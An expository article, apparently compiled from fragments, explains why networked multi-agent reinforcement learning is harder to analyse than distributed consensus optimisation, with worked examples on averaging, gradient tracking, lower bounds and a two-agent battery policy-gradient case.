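# Why distributed reinforcement learning is harder than distributed consensus optimisation

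## The two problems and the claim that one is harder

In distributed reinforcement learning, several decision makers, called agents, learn from experience to run a shared system without a central computer. In consensus optimisation, an older, related field, agents also work without a central computer, but each holds one part of a cost function, and all of them look for the single point where the total cost is lowest. An agent may be a sensor, a battery or a generator. Each agent is a node in a communication network, a graph whose edges join agents that can exchange messages directly.

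Mathematicians know how fast the good algorithms for consensus optimisation are, and in many cases they have proved that no algorithm of the same kind could be faster. They have proved much less about distributed reinforcement learning, and some of those results are discouraging. The difference is not obvious, because the two problems use the same networks, the same kind of messages and often the same averaging step.

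### Agreeing on one vector

Number the agents from 1 to N. Agent i has a private cost function f_i, which assigns a cost to every vector x. The task is to

minimise f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_N(x) over all x,

although no agent has more than its own term of the sum. Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017), in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*, describe the working arrangement. Every agent keeps its own copy x_i of the unknown, computes the gradient of f_i at that copy, and trades messages with its neighbours. The agents have succeeded when all the copies are equal and their common value minimises the sum. Lee, He and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same task as minimising f_1(x_1) + … + f_N(x_N) subject to x_1 = x_2 = … = x_N, which shows that agreement is a constraint on the solution as well as a way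 of reaching it.

Suppose three thermometers in one room read 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and let f_i(x) be the squared difference between x and reading i. The sum of the three squares is smallest at the mean, 21, which cannot be computed from any one reading. Similarly, in a sensor network with independent errors, the most likely value of an unknown x minimises a sum in which each sensor contributes the negative logarithm of the probability of its own measurement. The private functions can also include constraints. *A Fast Proximal-Gradient Algorithm for Decentralised Optimisation* (2026) gives each agent a smooth function plus a second term that can be infinite, which rules out any x that breaches that agent's constraints. The paper's applications include smart grids and fleets of electric vehicles.

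Nedić and colleagues point out that in a large network, a computer that collects everything becomes a bottleneck, its failure stops the whole system, and low-power radios may not reach it. *A Communication Complexity Lower Bound for Nonuniformly Convex Consensus Optimization* (Yarmoshik and Klimenko, 2026) uses a model in which agents may pass on gradients and combinations of gradients but never the functions themselves. Without that rule the problem would be nearly trivial, because every agent could forward all it had heard, and after as many rounds as there are links between the two most distant nodes, each could solve the whole problem. Under the rule, an algorithm's efficiency is measured by the number of communication rounds and the number of gradients it needs.

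Distributed consensus optimisation dates from work on parallel computing in the 1980s. Interest revived with papers such as Nedić and Ozdaglar's *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization* (2009), which gave a method for minimising sums of convex functions over a network whose links change, and showed how fast it converges. In 2026 Yarmoshik and Klimenko referred to a "well-established complexity theory" whose upper and lower bounds match in many set-ups, though their paper deals with a case where a gap remains.

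In distributed consensus optimisation, the functions f_i do not change while the agents work, just as the temperature of the room does not depend on what the thermometers compute. Each agent can evaluate its gradient at any x, and a bad early guess only delays the solution.

### Decisions with consequences

The Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of decisions that affect what happens next. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each such move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

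A home battery is a small example with two states, full and empty. When it is full, its controller can sell the charge for 2 euros, which leaves it empty. When it is empty, the controller can buy a charge for 1 euro, which leaves it full. In either state the controller can also wait, which earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, for each state, such as "sell when full, buy when empty". The return is the sum of present and future rewards, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step into the future. With γ = 0.9, the return of this example policy from an empty battery is −1 + 0.9·2 − 0.81·1 + 0.729·2 − …, or about 4.21 euros.

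The value function V of a policy is the expected return from each state under that policy. For the battery the two values determine each other:

V(full) = 2 + 0.9·V(empty) and V(empty) = −1 + 0.9·V(full),

so V(full) is about 5.79 and V(empty) about 4.21. The Q-function adds a choice of action. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s now and following the policy from then on. For the empty battery Q(empty, buy) is 4.21, while Q(empty, wait) is 0.9·4.21, or 3.79. Judged by the next reward alone, waiting is a euro better than buying. Judged by the Q-function it is 42 cents worse.

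The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the controller plans, with an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ), here 10 steps. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and for this battery, buying is better than waiting forever only if γ exceeds one half. Some authors drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step, which is half a euro for the buy-and-sell policy. The sum of all future rewards would then grow without limit, so the Q-function instead sums each reward minus the average.

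A controller that knows the transition probabilities and rewards can compute the best policy from equations like the pair above. Reinforcement learning is for a controller that lacks this knowledge and must learn from the states and rewards it observes while acting.

### Many agents, one system

With N such batteries on one street cable, each owner's reward depends on what the others do, and so does the cable's condition afterwards. If many charge in the same hour, the price rises for all of them and the cable heats up, so it can carry less in the next hour.

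Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, gave the general form of this situation the name networked multi-agent MDP. There is one global state s. Each agent i chooses an action a^i from its own set, and the actions together form the joint action a = (a^1, …, a^N). The system moves to s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), which depends on everybody's action. Agent i receives a reward whose expected value is R^i(s, a). A communication network, which may change from step to step, connects the agents. All of them observe the state and the joint action, but each observes only its own reward. Their common goal is to maximise the long-run average of the team's reward,

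J = lim (1/T) · Σ_t E[(r^1_t + … + r^N_t)/N] as the number of steps T grows,

where r^i_t is agent i's reward at step t and E stands for the expected value. The 2019 review has the same model with discounting in place of the time average.

The agents look for a set of policies, one for each agent. Given the state, they choose their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product π^1(a^1|s) · … · π^N(a^N|s). A joint policy of this form is called a product policy.

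The agents need the network because their rewards are private. If they all received the same reward and observed the state and the joint action, each could run an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm in parallel, and Lee and colleagues note that all of them would reach the optimal Q-function without communicating. On the street cable, a battery that buys at a busy hour observes its own bill but not how much it has added to its neighbours' bills, so it cannot estimate the team's Q-function by itself.

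The joint state and action spaces also grow quickly with the number of batteries. Twenty batteries with two states and two actions each have about a million joint states, even without counting the temperature of the cable, and about a million joint actions, so a table of the Q-function would need roughly a trillion entries.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, the agents are the nodes of a wireless sensor network that passes data packets to a destination. A node can forward a packet to one of its neighbours, send back an acknowledgement, or drop the packet, and it earns a reward of 1 when it receives an acknowledgement. Each node observes only its own rewards, but the quality of a route depends on every node along it. In both examples the agents form a team. If each owner cared only about their own bill, the model would be a Markov game, and the goal would be to find an equilibrium, where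 no owner could gain by deviating alone.

### The claim and its wording

The distinction between the two problems appears in an appendix to the 2018 paper, where Zhang and colleagues sort earlier work on networked agents into two lines. In one, the agents only have to reach a stable common condition, as vehicles do when they hold a formation. In the other, the agents solve an optimisation problem together. They call this second problem static because the function the agents minimise is deterministic and the agents' actions do not change the system's state. Their own model is dynamic, and its goal is a long-term return. The appendix does not rank the two problems by difficulty.

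Zhang, Yang and Başar ranked the two problems a year later, in their 2019 review. They say that most results in consensus optimisation solve "static/one-stage decision-making problems", which are "easier to analyze compared to RL", where present decisions have long-term effects. Their longer survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), calls the networked sequential problem "relatively less-investigated". It gives the same two differences, system dynamics and a long-term objective, and lists sensor networks and smart grids among the problem's applications.

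One-stage problems have no dynamics by definition, and "less-investigated" described the literature of 2019. The important claim is "easier to analyze", which the paper makes in passing, without a theorem or a measure of difficulty to support it. This claim concerns what one can prove about an algorithm, which is not quite the same as how long the algorithm takes to run.

A simple argument supports the claim. When a networked multi-agent MDP has a single state and γ is zero, the problem is just to choose the joint action with the highest average immediate reward. This is consensus optimisation, with x as the joint action and f_i as −R^i. A method that solved every networked multi-agent MDP would therefore solve these one-stage problems too, but a method that solved the one-stage problems may not solve every MDP. This argument compares only the worst cases, and many particular sequential problems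 are easy, including the two-state battery.

Consensus optimisation is easier partly because of convex costs, an advantage that would remain with or without dynamics. Nedić and colleagues assume throughout that every f_i is convex, and a convex function has no local minimum worse than its global one. Without convexity, an algorithm can get stuck at a poor point in a one-stage problem just as it can in a sequential one.

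If the agents keep their policies fixed and only estimate the value function, as a weighted sum of given features, the data come from an unchanging distribution and the objective becomes convex. The longer 2019 survey reports that, for this task, researchers had proved how accurate the estimates are after a finite number of steps. For most algorithms that also improve the policies, they had proved only that the algorithm eventually converges. Both tasks involve a system whose state changes over time and a return that includes future rewards, so a good part of the difficulty seems to begin when the policies change, which the phrase "long-term effect" does not quite capture.

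The shorter review, by Zhang and colleagues, lists more obstacles than its one-line comparison suggests: goals that may conflict, an environment that shifts for each agent as the others learn, a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents, and information that is scattered among the agents. Agents on a team don't have conflicting goals, but the other three obstacles remain, and none of them is simply a matter of looking far ahead.

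### Four settings under one name

Researchers use "distributed reinforcement learning" and similar terms for at least four different settings, and the claim is stronger for some of them than for others.

(a) Every agent has its own copy of the same MDP. An example is a thousand identical batteries in houses that share no cable. No battery's action affects another's state, and the agents cooperate only to learn faster from pooled experience. Much of this work is called federated reinforcement learning, in which the agents report to a central server. In *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, Maity and Mitra (2026) let a small fraction of the agents behave arbitrarily, even maliciously. They prove that their algorithm still converges exactly to the optimal value function as the samples accumulate, that it learns at a near-optimal rate which benefits from the collaboration,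 and that the number of communication rounds it needs is constant up to logarithmic factors. In *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation and Logarithmic Communication* (2026), all agents follow one common policy within each round, and communication is measured by how many numbers pass between agents and server. When the copies are identical, the agents all seek the same object, much as in consensus optimisation, and given guarantees as strong as Maity and Mitra's, little of the claim that the distributed learning problem is harder holds here. Zhang and colleagues did not have this setting in mind, since their 2018 paper places "totally decoupled" tasks outside multi-agent reinforcement learning.

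(b) In the networked multi-agent MDP, all agents see one global state and have private rewards. The communication network specifies only who can talk to whom. Any agent's action may affect everyone through the global state, even agents it cannot talk to.

(c) Each agent has a local state, and the states influence one another through the network. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study a version in which an agent's next state depends on its own action and on the present states of itself and its immediate neighbours. Its reward depends only on its own state and action, and its policy may use only its own state. During learning it can draw on information from agents up to k links away. The graph now describes both who communicates and who affects whom. Influence travels one link per step, so over a long enough run even a distant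 agent can affect an agent's return. Zhang and colleagues show by counterexample that learning with local policies can stop at a joint policy that is not the best one. They conclude that in general one can guarantee only that the agents reach a stationary point, a set of policy parameters at which the gradient of the return is zero. To get global guarantees, they have to add a term to the objective that rewards randomness in the policies. The difference in guarantees therefore remained for this setting in November 2026, seven years after the review.

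(d) The agents have partial observations and cannot communicate. The usual model is the decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP. *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) defines it alongside distributed optimisation. Each agent receives an observation that typically depends on the state, but it observes neither the state nor the joint action. The team shares a common reward, so the difficulty is hidden states rather than private rewards. An agent that learns alone treats its teammates as part of the environment, so the environment's rules seem to change whenever a teammate learns something. Varela and colleagues let their agents communicate over a network during learning, which puts their method somewhere between (b) and (d).

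Spreading one learner's computation over many machines is a different problem. In the asynchronous actor-critic algorithm A3C, for instance, the parallel workers do not affect one another's tasks, and Zhang and colleagues note that a central controller coordinates their updates.

Setting (b) is the closest to consensus optimisation of the settings in which agents affect one another, because every agent still sees the whole system and keeps only its own part of the objective private. In this setting, the two problems differ as follows.

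| | Consensus optimisation | Networked multi-agent MDP |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown | One vector x, the same for all agents | A set of N policies, one per agent |
| Source of the data | Fixed functions, which each agent can evaluate at any x | States and rewards that arise while the agents act, and that depend on their current policies |
| Objective | The sum of the private costs at x | The team-average reward over the long run, discounted or averaged over time |
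| What each agent knows | Its own cost function and its neighbours' messages | The global state, the joint action, its own reward and its neighbours' messages |

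## How agents solve a one-stage problem by averaging

Most algorithms for consensus optimisation use a simpler procedure called average consensus, in which agents find the mean of their private numbers without any one agent collecting them all.

### Average consensus

Three agents in a line hold the numbers 18, 21 and 30. The two outer agents can talk only to the middle one. In every round, each agent sends its number to its neighbours, then replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and theirs. The weights make up the mixing matrix W, which has one row per agent: (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). The outer agents give each other zero weight because they share no link.

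| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 21 | 30 | 7 |
| 1 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 4 |
| 2 | 20.33 | 23 | 25.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 21.22 | 23 | 24.78 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 22.90 | 23 | 23.10 | 0.10 |

The mean is 23, and from round 1 on the error shrinks by a factor of 2/3 a round. This is because the starting errors (−5, −2, 7) are the sum of two patterns, (−6, 0, 6) and (1, −2, 1). One round of averaging multiplies the first by 2/3 and reduces the second to zero. The multipliers 2/3 and 0 are eigenvalues of W. Its remaining eigenvalue is 1, which belongs to the pattern where all agents hold the same number. The spectral gap g is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues, so g = 1/3 here.

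The agents reach the true mean because each column of W also sums to 1, so the total of 69 never changes. If each agent instead took a plain average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers, the outer agents would use weights of 1/2, the columns would no longer sum to 1, and all three agents would settle on 22.7, because the middle agent would have too much influence. In their survey, Nedić and colleagues describe a remedy called the Metropolis rule. Two neighbours give each other's number a weight of one over the larger of their neighbour counts, and each agent gives the remaining weight to its own number. If every agent counts itself as a neighbour, the rule gives the weights in the example. The agents need to exchange only their neighbour counts to compute the weights.

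Cutting the error to a fraction ε of its starting size takes at most about (1/g)·ln(1/ε) rounds. Three agents in a line need six rounds to cut the error to a tenth. In a line of 30 agents with the same rule, g is about 0.0037, and the slowest-fading part of the error takes about 630 rounds to fall to a tenth. For a slightly more cautious version of the rule, the survey's bounds grow with the square of the number of agents on a line and in direct proportion to it on a torus, which is a grid whose edges wrap round. On an expander, a network with few links but short routes everywhere, the bounds do not grow with the number of agents.

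A small change speeds up averaging a great deal. Each agent remembers its previous number as well as its current one and overshoots slightly in the direction in which it has been moving. In the simplest version,

a(r+1) = (1 + η)·W·a(r) − η·a(r−1),

where a(r) lists the agents' numbers in round r and η sets the amount of overshoot. With the best coefficients, which come from Chebyshev polynomials, the number of rounds grows with 1/√g instead of 1/g. Dvinskikh, Novitskii and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Consensus and Decentralized Optimization over Slowly Varying Networks*, give a formula for the remaining error, and by that formula the line of 30 agents needs 29 rounds instead of 630. A single message needs just as long to travel from one end of the line to the other. The agents do have to know something about the whole network to choose the coefficients, such as a lower bound on g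 or, in a variant in Nedić and colleagues' survey, an upper bound on the number of agents.

### Adding the gradients

The distributed subgradient method of Nedić and Ozdaglar adds one term to the averaging step:

x_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij·x_j(k) − α·d_i(k).

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, α is the step size, and the vector d_i(k) is a subgradient of f_i at x_i(k). A subgradient is the ordinary gradient where f_i has one. At a kink, it is the slope of any line that touches the function there and never rises above it.

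Suppose the three agents have the cost functions f_i(x) = ½(x − b_i)², with b_i equal to 18, 21 and 30. The sum is smallest at 23. If all three copies are already at 23, averaging changes nothing, but the gradients x − b_i are 5, 2 and −7. They add up to zero, which is why 23 is the optimum, but none of them is zero. With α = 0.1, the next step therefore moves the agents off the optimum to 22.5, 22.8 and 23.7. In later rounds averaging pulls them together while their own gradients pull them apart, and they settle at about 21.7, 22.8 and 24.5. With α = 0.01 they settle much closer together, at 22.8, 23.0 and 23.2, but take about ten times as long to do so from a distant start.

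Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects*, bound the error after k rounds by a term proportional to 1/(αk), where α is the step size, plus terms proportional to α that remain however long the agents run. The constants in an earlier analysis grew exponentially with the number of agents, and the 2008 paper reduced this to polynomial growth. Rounding the numbers that agents store and send adds further terms to the bound.

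The agents can remove the lasting error by shrinking the step as they go. The steps must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/k. This works, but slowly. For a run of T rounds with a step of 1/√T, the survey's error bound is

(D² + G²)/(2√T) + G²/(g√T),

where D is the initial distance from the optimum and G is a bound on the subgradients. A single computer holding all the functions would have the error (D² + G²)/(2√T) too. The rest, G²/(g√T), comes from the network, and the survey calls the factor 1/g the "price of decentralization". Either way, ten times the accuracy costs a hundred times as many rounds.

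Gradient tracking removes the lasting error without shrinking the step. Each agent keeps a second vector, y_i, as a running estimate of the average gradient across the network, and steps along y_i instead of its own gradient. In the version known as DIGing,

x_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij·x_j(k) − α·y_i(k),

y_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij·y_j(k) + ∇f_i(x_i(k+1)) − ∇f_i(x_i(k)),

and y_i(0) is agent i's own gradient at its starting point. Averaging leaves the total of the y_i unchanged, and the added difference accounts for whatever has changed in agent i's gradient since the last round. The mean of the y_i therefore always equals the mean of the current gradients. As the copies settle down, the differences vanish, averaging makes the y_i equal, and all of them approach the mean gradient. At 23 that mean is zero, so the three agents stay there even though their own gradients are still 5, 2 and −7. With α = 0.1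 and a start from zero, their error eventually falls by a tenth every round, with no floor.

EXTRA, a slightly older method, does the same without a separate y_i. With x(k) as the list of all the copies and I as the identity matrix, its update is

x(k+2) = (I + W)·x(k+1) − ½(I + W)·x(k) − α·[∇f(x(k+1)) − ∇f(x(k))],

after a first step of the ordinary kind. If one eliminates the y_i from DIGing's two lines, an update of the same form remains, with slightly different matrices. Both methods converge geometrically when the private costs are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that their curvature has an upper limit L and a lower limit μ above zero. The original proof for EXTRA covered only fixed networks, while the one for DIGing also covers networks whose links change.

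### The best possible speed

The ratio κ = L/μ is the condition number. It is 1 for a perfectly round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley, where gradients point mostly at the walls. Scaman, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal algorithms for smooth and strongly convex distributed optimization in networks*, proved how much time any algorithm needs in terms of κ and the network. Suppose that computing a gradient takes one unit of time and sending a vector to a neighbour takes τ units. For any value of the gap there are then a network and a set of costs on which every algorithm of a broad class needs a time of at least the order of

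√κ · (1 + τ/√g) · ln(1/ε)

to reach accuracy ε. The class includes every method in which agents combine vectors that they have computed or received. Scaman and colleagues define the gap by a slightly different ratio of eigenvalues, which plays the same role as g.

Their proof starts with a function that is already hard for a single computer, because each gradient reveals only one new coordinate of the solution. It splits this function between two groups of agents near opposite ends of a line, so that one group can find only the even coordinates and the other only the odd ones. After one group finds a coordinate, information must therefore travel along the line before the other group can find the next, which takes about 1/√g rounds.

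The same paper gives an algorithm that meets the bound up to a constant factor. The algorithm treats agreement between the copies as a constraint and applies Nesterov's accelerated gradient method to the dual problem, in which each constraint has a multiplier. Between gradient steps, the agents run about 1/√g rounds of accelerated averaging. For κ = 100 and g = 1/400, the bound is about 10 gradient steps and 200 communication rounds to reduce the error by a factor of e, ignoring constants.

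However, each step of this algorithm requires a dual gradient, which means the agent has to find the point at which f_i has a given slope. This can be as hard as minimising f_i, as Kovalev, Salim and Richtárik (2020) point out in *Optimal and Practical Algorithms for Smooth and Strongly Convex Decentralized Optimization*. Their algorithm uses only ordinary gradients, which give the slope of f_i at a given point, and still matches both lower limits, of order √κ·ln(1/ε) for gradient computations and √(κ/g)·ln(1/ε) for communication rounds.

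Costs with kinks, such as the absolute distance |x − b_i|, are slower to minimise, but the network matters less for them. Scaman, Bach and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Algorithms for Non-Smooth Distributed Optimization in Networks*, proved a lower bound of order

(RG/ε)·τ/√g + (RG/ε)²

and gave an algorithm that attains it. R is the radius of the region the agents search, and G limits how steep the costs are. The network appears only in the term with 1/ε, which grows much more slowly than the one with 1/ε². With RG = 1, ε = 0.01, τ = 1 and the same g of 1/400, communication takes about 2,000 units of time and computation about 10,000.

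"Optimal" here means optimal for the worst network with a given gap. On a star, where one hub connects to every other agent, any two agents are at most two links apart, yet 1/√g is about √N. An algorithm designed for the star could be much faster by sending everything through the hub, though only while the hub works.

### Noisy gradients, changing networks and non-convex costs

In many applications, an agent can only estimate its gradient from a few random samples. Acceleration then becomes risky because it can amplify the disagreement between agents. Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Accelerated Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent for Strongly Convex Optimization*, describe an earlier method that accelerated the optimisation but ended up needing more communication than the plain one. Theirs averages R gradient samples before each step and then runs R rounds of accelerated averaging, so that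 noise and disagreement fall together. The number of rounds is, up to logarithms, of order

σ²/(μNε) + √(κ/g),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With κ = 100 and g = 1/400, the part that depends on the network is 200, compared with κ/g = 40,000 for ordinary gradient tracking.

For noisy costs that are convex but not strongly convex, the corresponding result dates from shortly before December 2026. In *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks*, Kluger, Attia and Koren (2026) ask how many agents can share a fixed budget of m gradient samples and still match the accuracy of one computer that uses them all. The best earlier method allowed about g·√m agents, and theirs allows about √g·m^(3/4). For a hundred million samples and g = 0.01, this raises the limit from about 100 to about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method of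 the usual kind can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

Agents can take longer to solve the problem when the network changes. If the links can change arbitrarily from round to round, the worst-case dependence on the network goes back from 1/√g to 1/g, and Dvinskikh and colleagues report that replacing a single link in every round can cause this. Their method keeps the faster rate if the changes are small or rare. For a network with 1/g of about 400, abrupt changes must be at least about 20 rounds apart. If the network changes in every round, the mixing weights can change only by on the order of one part in 8,000 each time, which is a strict condition for a group of moving robots, for example.

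When links are one-way, agents may be unable to choose weights whose columns sum to 1, which is how the three agents ended up at 22.7. *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks* (2025) gives the first lower bound for noisy, non-convex problems where only the rows of the weights must sum to 1. The bound depends on a generalised spectral gap and on how unevenly the agents influence the result.

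Without convexity, the agents aim only to approach a point where the gradient is small. *Revisiting Optimal Convergence Rate for Smooth and Non-convex Stochastic Decentralized Optimization* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that after T rounds the expected squared gradient is, in the worst case, at least of the order of σ/√(NT) + 1/(T√g), and nearly attains this rate with a simple method. In October 2026, *Dimension-Free Decentralized Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* extended guarantees of this kind to non-convex costs with kinks, where the agents look for a point near which some average of gradients is small. Finding one takes about 1/(δε³) gradient samples, which is the best possible number even for one computer; here δ is the radius of the neighbourhood and ε is the size of the averaged gradient.

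Some questions about convex problems are also still open. Most of the optimal rates depend on the condition number of the worst private cost, which can be much larger than the condition number of the sum. Let one agent's cost be x² for negative x and zero otherwise, and another's be x² for positive x and zero otherwise. Each cost is flat on one side, so the private condition numbers are infinite, but the sum is x², which has a condition number of 1. Yarmoshik and Klimenko study rates that depend only on the condition number of the sum. They show that any such rate on changing networks must include an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. The best known algorithm for fixed networks has two extra logarithmic terms, one of which is unavoidable. Nobody has yet shown whether the other is.

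### Four properties behind the guarantees

All these results rely, to a greater or lesser degree, on four properties of the one-stage problem.

1. Every agent holds a copy of the same unknown.
2. Each agent can compute its own gradient from its own data.
3. The data do not depend on the current guess.
4. The sum of the costs is convex.

Averaging makes sense because of property 1. If three agents hold three guesses at the same vector, the mean of the guesses is also a guess at that vector. This property still holds when each agent has its own decision to make, provided x lists everybody's decisions, but then each message contains the whole list. *Optimality in Decentralized Optimization under Bandwidth Constraints* (2026) shows that on sparse networks with equally fast links and sufficiently noisy gradients, the shortest possible running time includes a term proportional to the length of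 x divided by the bandwidth, even if all agents have the same cost function. Sometimes the agents can agree on something shorter, as when generators settle on a common price and each works out its own output from it, but this requires costs that separate in a convenient way.

Property 2 can be weakened to allow noisy gradients, provided that the noise averages to zero. For smooth and strongly convex costs with exact gradients, each tenfold gain in accuracy takes a fixed number of extra steps. With noisy gradients, it takes about ten times as many samples, but the N agents share them, so each needs only 1/N of the total.

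If property 4 does not hold, the guarantee depends on what replaces it. Individual costs may be non-convex as long as their sum is strongly convex, but the guarantee then worsens by logarithmic factors. If the sum is non-convex, the agents are normally guaranteed to reach only a stationary point. Yuan and colleagues also analyse an exception, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least proportional to the gap between the cost and its minimum. Every stationary point is then a global optimum, and the agents again converge quickly to the best value.

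Property 3 is easy to overlook because consensus optimisation usually has it. In Sun and Yuan's model, agent i draws its samples from a distribution D_i that stays the same regardless of the x the agents try, so a measurement from the first round is still valid in the thousandth. The network may change, as long as the changes don't depend on the agents' estimates, and a constant step then leaves only a bounded error. *Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization with State-Dependent Communication* (2010) studies the case where the agents' current estimates affect which of them can communicate. The paper proves convergence under suitable conditions, but it also gives an example in which the estimates diverge with probability one, whatever constant step the agents use.

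## What changes when actions change the state

A made-up example, small enough to solve by hand, shows what happens to these four properties when the agents' actions change the system they are learning about.

### Two agents and one battery

Two agents share a battery. At each step when it is charged, agent 1 draws one unit with probability p and agent 2 independently draws one unit with probability q. A unit is worth 1 to the agent that draws it. If at most one of them draws, the battery is charged again at the next step. If both draw, it is empty for two steps, during which neither agent earns anything.

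Over a single step that starts with a charged battery, the expected team reward is p + q. Each agent has its own term, so the gradient in p is 1 whatever agent 2 does. Both agents can find the best answer, p = q = 1, without exchanging messages.

To find the long-run average, count the steps from one charged step to the next. There is one step, or three if both agents draw, which happens with probability pq. The expected number of steps is therefore 1 + 2pq, the expected reward in that time is p + q, and the average team reward per step is

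J = (p + q)/(1 + 2pq).

Its gradient in p is (1 − 2q²)/(1 + 2pq)², whose sign depends only on q. Agent 1 should draw more often if agent 2 draws with probability below about 0.707, and less often if that probability is higher.

| p | q | Share of time charged | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 2's average reward | J | Gradient of J in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
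| 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1's average reward is p/(1 + 2pq), which rises with p for every value of q. Agent 2's is q/(1 + 2pq), which falls as p rises, unless q is zero. An agent that learns only from its own rewards will end up drawing at every opportunity, because those rewards don't include the other agent's loss. If both agents do this, the battery is empty two thirds of the time, and the team earns no more than if each had drawn half the time.

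Agent 1 cannot work out this harm from its own data. Suppose the value of a unit to agent 2 is v instead of 1. The numerator of the gradient is then 1 − 2vq². With q = 0.5, it is 0.5 if v is 1 and −1.5 if v is 5, so agent 1 should draw more in the first case and less in the second. Yet agent 1 observes the same battery and actions, and receives the same rewards, in both cases.

In consensus optimisation, costs are also private, but agent 2 would know its cost as a function of both p and q, so it could compute the derivative in p and pass it on. Here the agents cannot write down the formulas for their average rewards, because the formulas depend on how the battery behaves, which the agents have yet to learn. If they knew the formulas, the problem would be consensus optimisation with the pair (p, q) as the unknown vector.

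Even with the formulas, the problem would not be convex. The policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) each earn the team 1 per step, while their mean, (0.5, 0.5), earns 0.667. Averaging is therefore a poor way to combine policies, although it works well for guesses at a common vector. If the agents had to agree on one value for p and q, the best choice would be about 0.707, giving a J of about 0.707. The gradient is zero there, although better policies exist. If the values may differ, one agent can draw all the time while the other abstains, and J is 1.

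### The policy gradient theorem

For agents that do not know the dynamics, the usual way to find the gradient is the policy gradient theorem, which expresses it as an average over states and actions that occur while the agents act. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues proved a version for the networked multi-agent MDP:

∇_i J = E[∇_i log π^i(a^i|s) · A^i(s, a)].

Here ∇_i is the gradient with respect to the parameters of agent i's policy. E averages over states, weighted by the share of time the system spends in each, and over joint actions, weighted by their probabilities under the product policy. The factor ∇_i log π^i(a^i|s) is the direction in which agent i must change its parameters to make the action a^i more likely. The advantage A^i(s, a) is the team's Q-function at (s, a) minus its mean over agent i's possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

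In the battery example, an extra draw by agent 1 earns 1 immediately. If agent 2 draws too, the team also loses two steps, in which it would have earned an average of J per step. The extra draw is worth 1 − 2J if agent 2 draws and 1 if it does not, or 1 − 2qJ on average. The battery is charged for a share 1/(1 + 2pq) of the time, and multiplying this share by 1 − 2qJ gives the gradient found above. At p = q = 0.5, the gradient is (1 − 0.667) · 0.667, or 0.222.

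Under the theorem, agent i needs the derivative of only its own policy, so it does not need the other agents' policies. However, it also needs the team's Q-function, which it cannot estimate from its own rewards alone, so the agents still have to communicate.

The share of time the system spends in each state, which weights the average, also depends on every agent's policy. The gradient has no separate term for how these shares change with the parameters, because the Q-function already accounts for that, but the samples have to come from the system running under the current policies.

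The proof assumes that every action has a positive probability and that, under any policies, the system can reach every state from every other and does not move in a fixed cycle. The battery meets these conditions for all p and q strictly between 0 and 1. At p = q = 1 it repeats a three-step cycle, and at p = 1, q = 0 it is never empty. The best joint policy is therefore on the edge of the region the theorem covers, so agents relying on the theorem can approach that policy but not start from it.

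### Data that shift while the others learn

Suppose agent 1 keeps p at 0.5 while agent 2 raises q from 0.2 to 0.9. Agent 1's average reward falls from 0.42 to 0.26, although the battery works as before. The gradient of J in p changes from 0.64 to −0.17. If agent 1 still relies on what it learned earlier, it will move p in the wrong direction.

Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes it as the fundamental difference between learning alone and learning among others, and notes that it invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms. Those algorithms usually assume that the expected consequences of an action in a given state don't change over time. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) observes that, in the extreme case, past experience becomes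 irrelevant for judging present actions and learning is impossible.

The harm caused by agents changing their policies simultaneously depends on the method. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2014) considers a team with a common reward and separate policies. If each agent follows the gradient for its own parameters, without knowing what the others choose, the agents make exactly the same updates as a central learner that follows the joint gradient on the same data. Two battery agents that both received the team's total reward could therefore improve J together while ignoring each other, though the theorem guarantees only a local optimum. The simultaneous changes invalidate any estimate made from older data, including a Q-function that took a long time to learn, but they do not invalidate the gradient itself.

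### Costs that change by themselves

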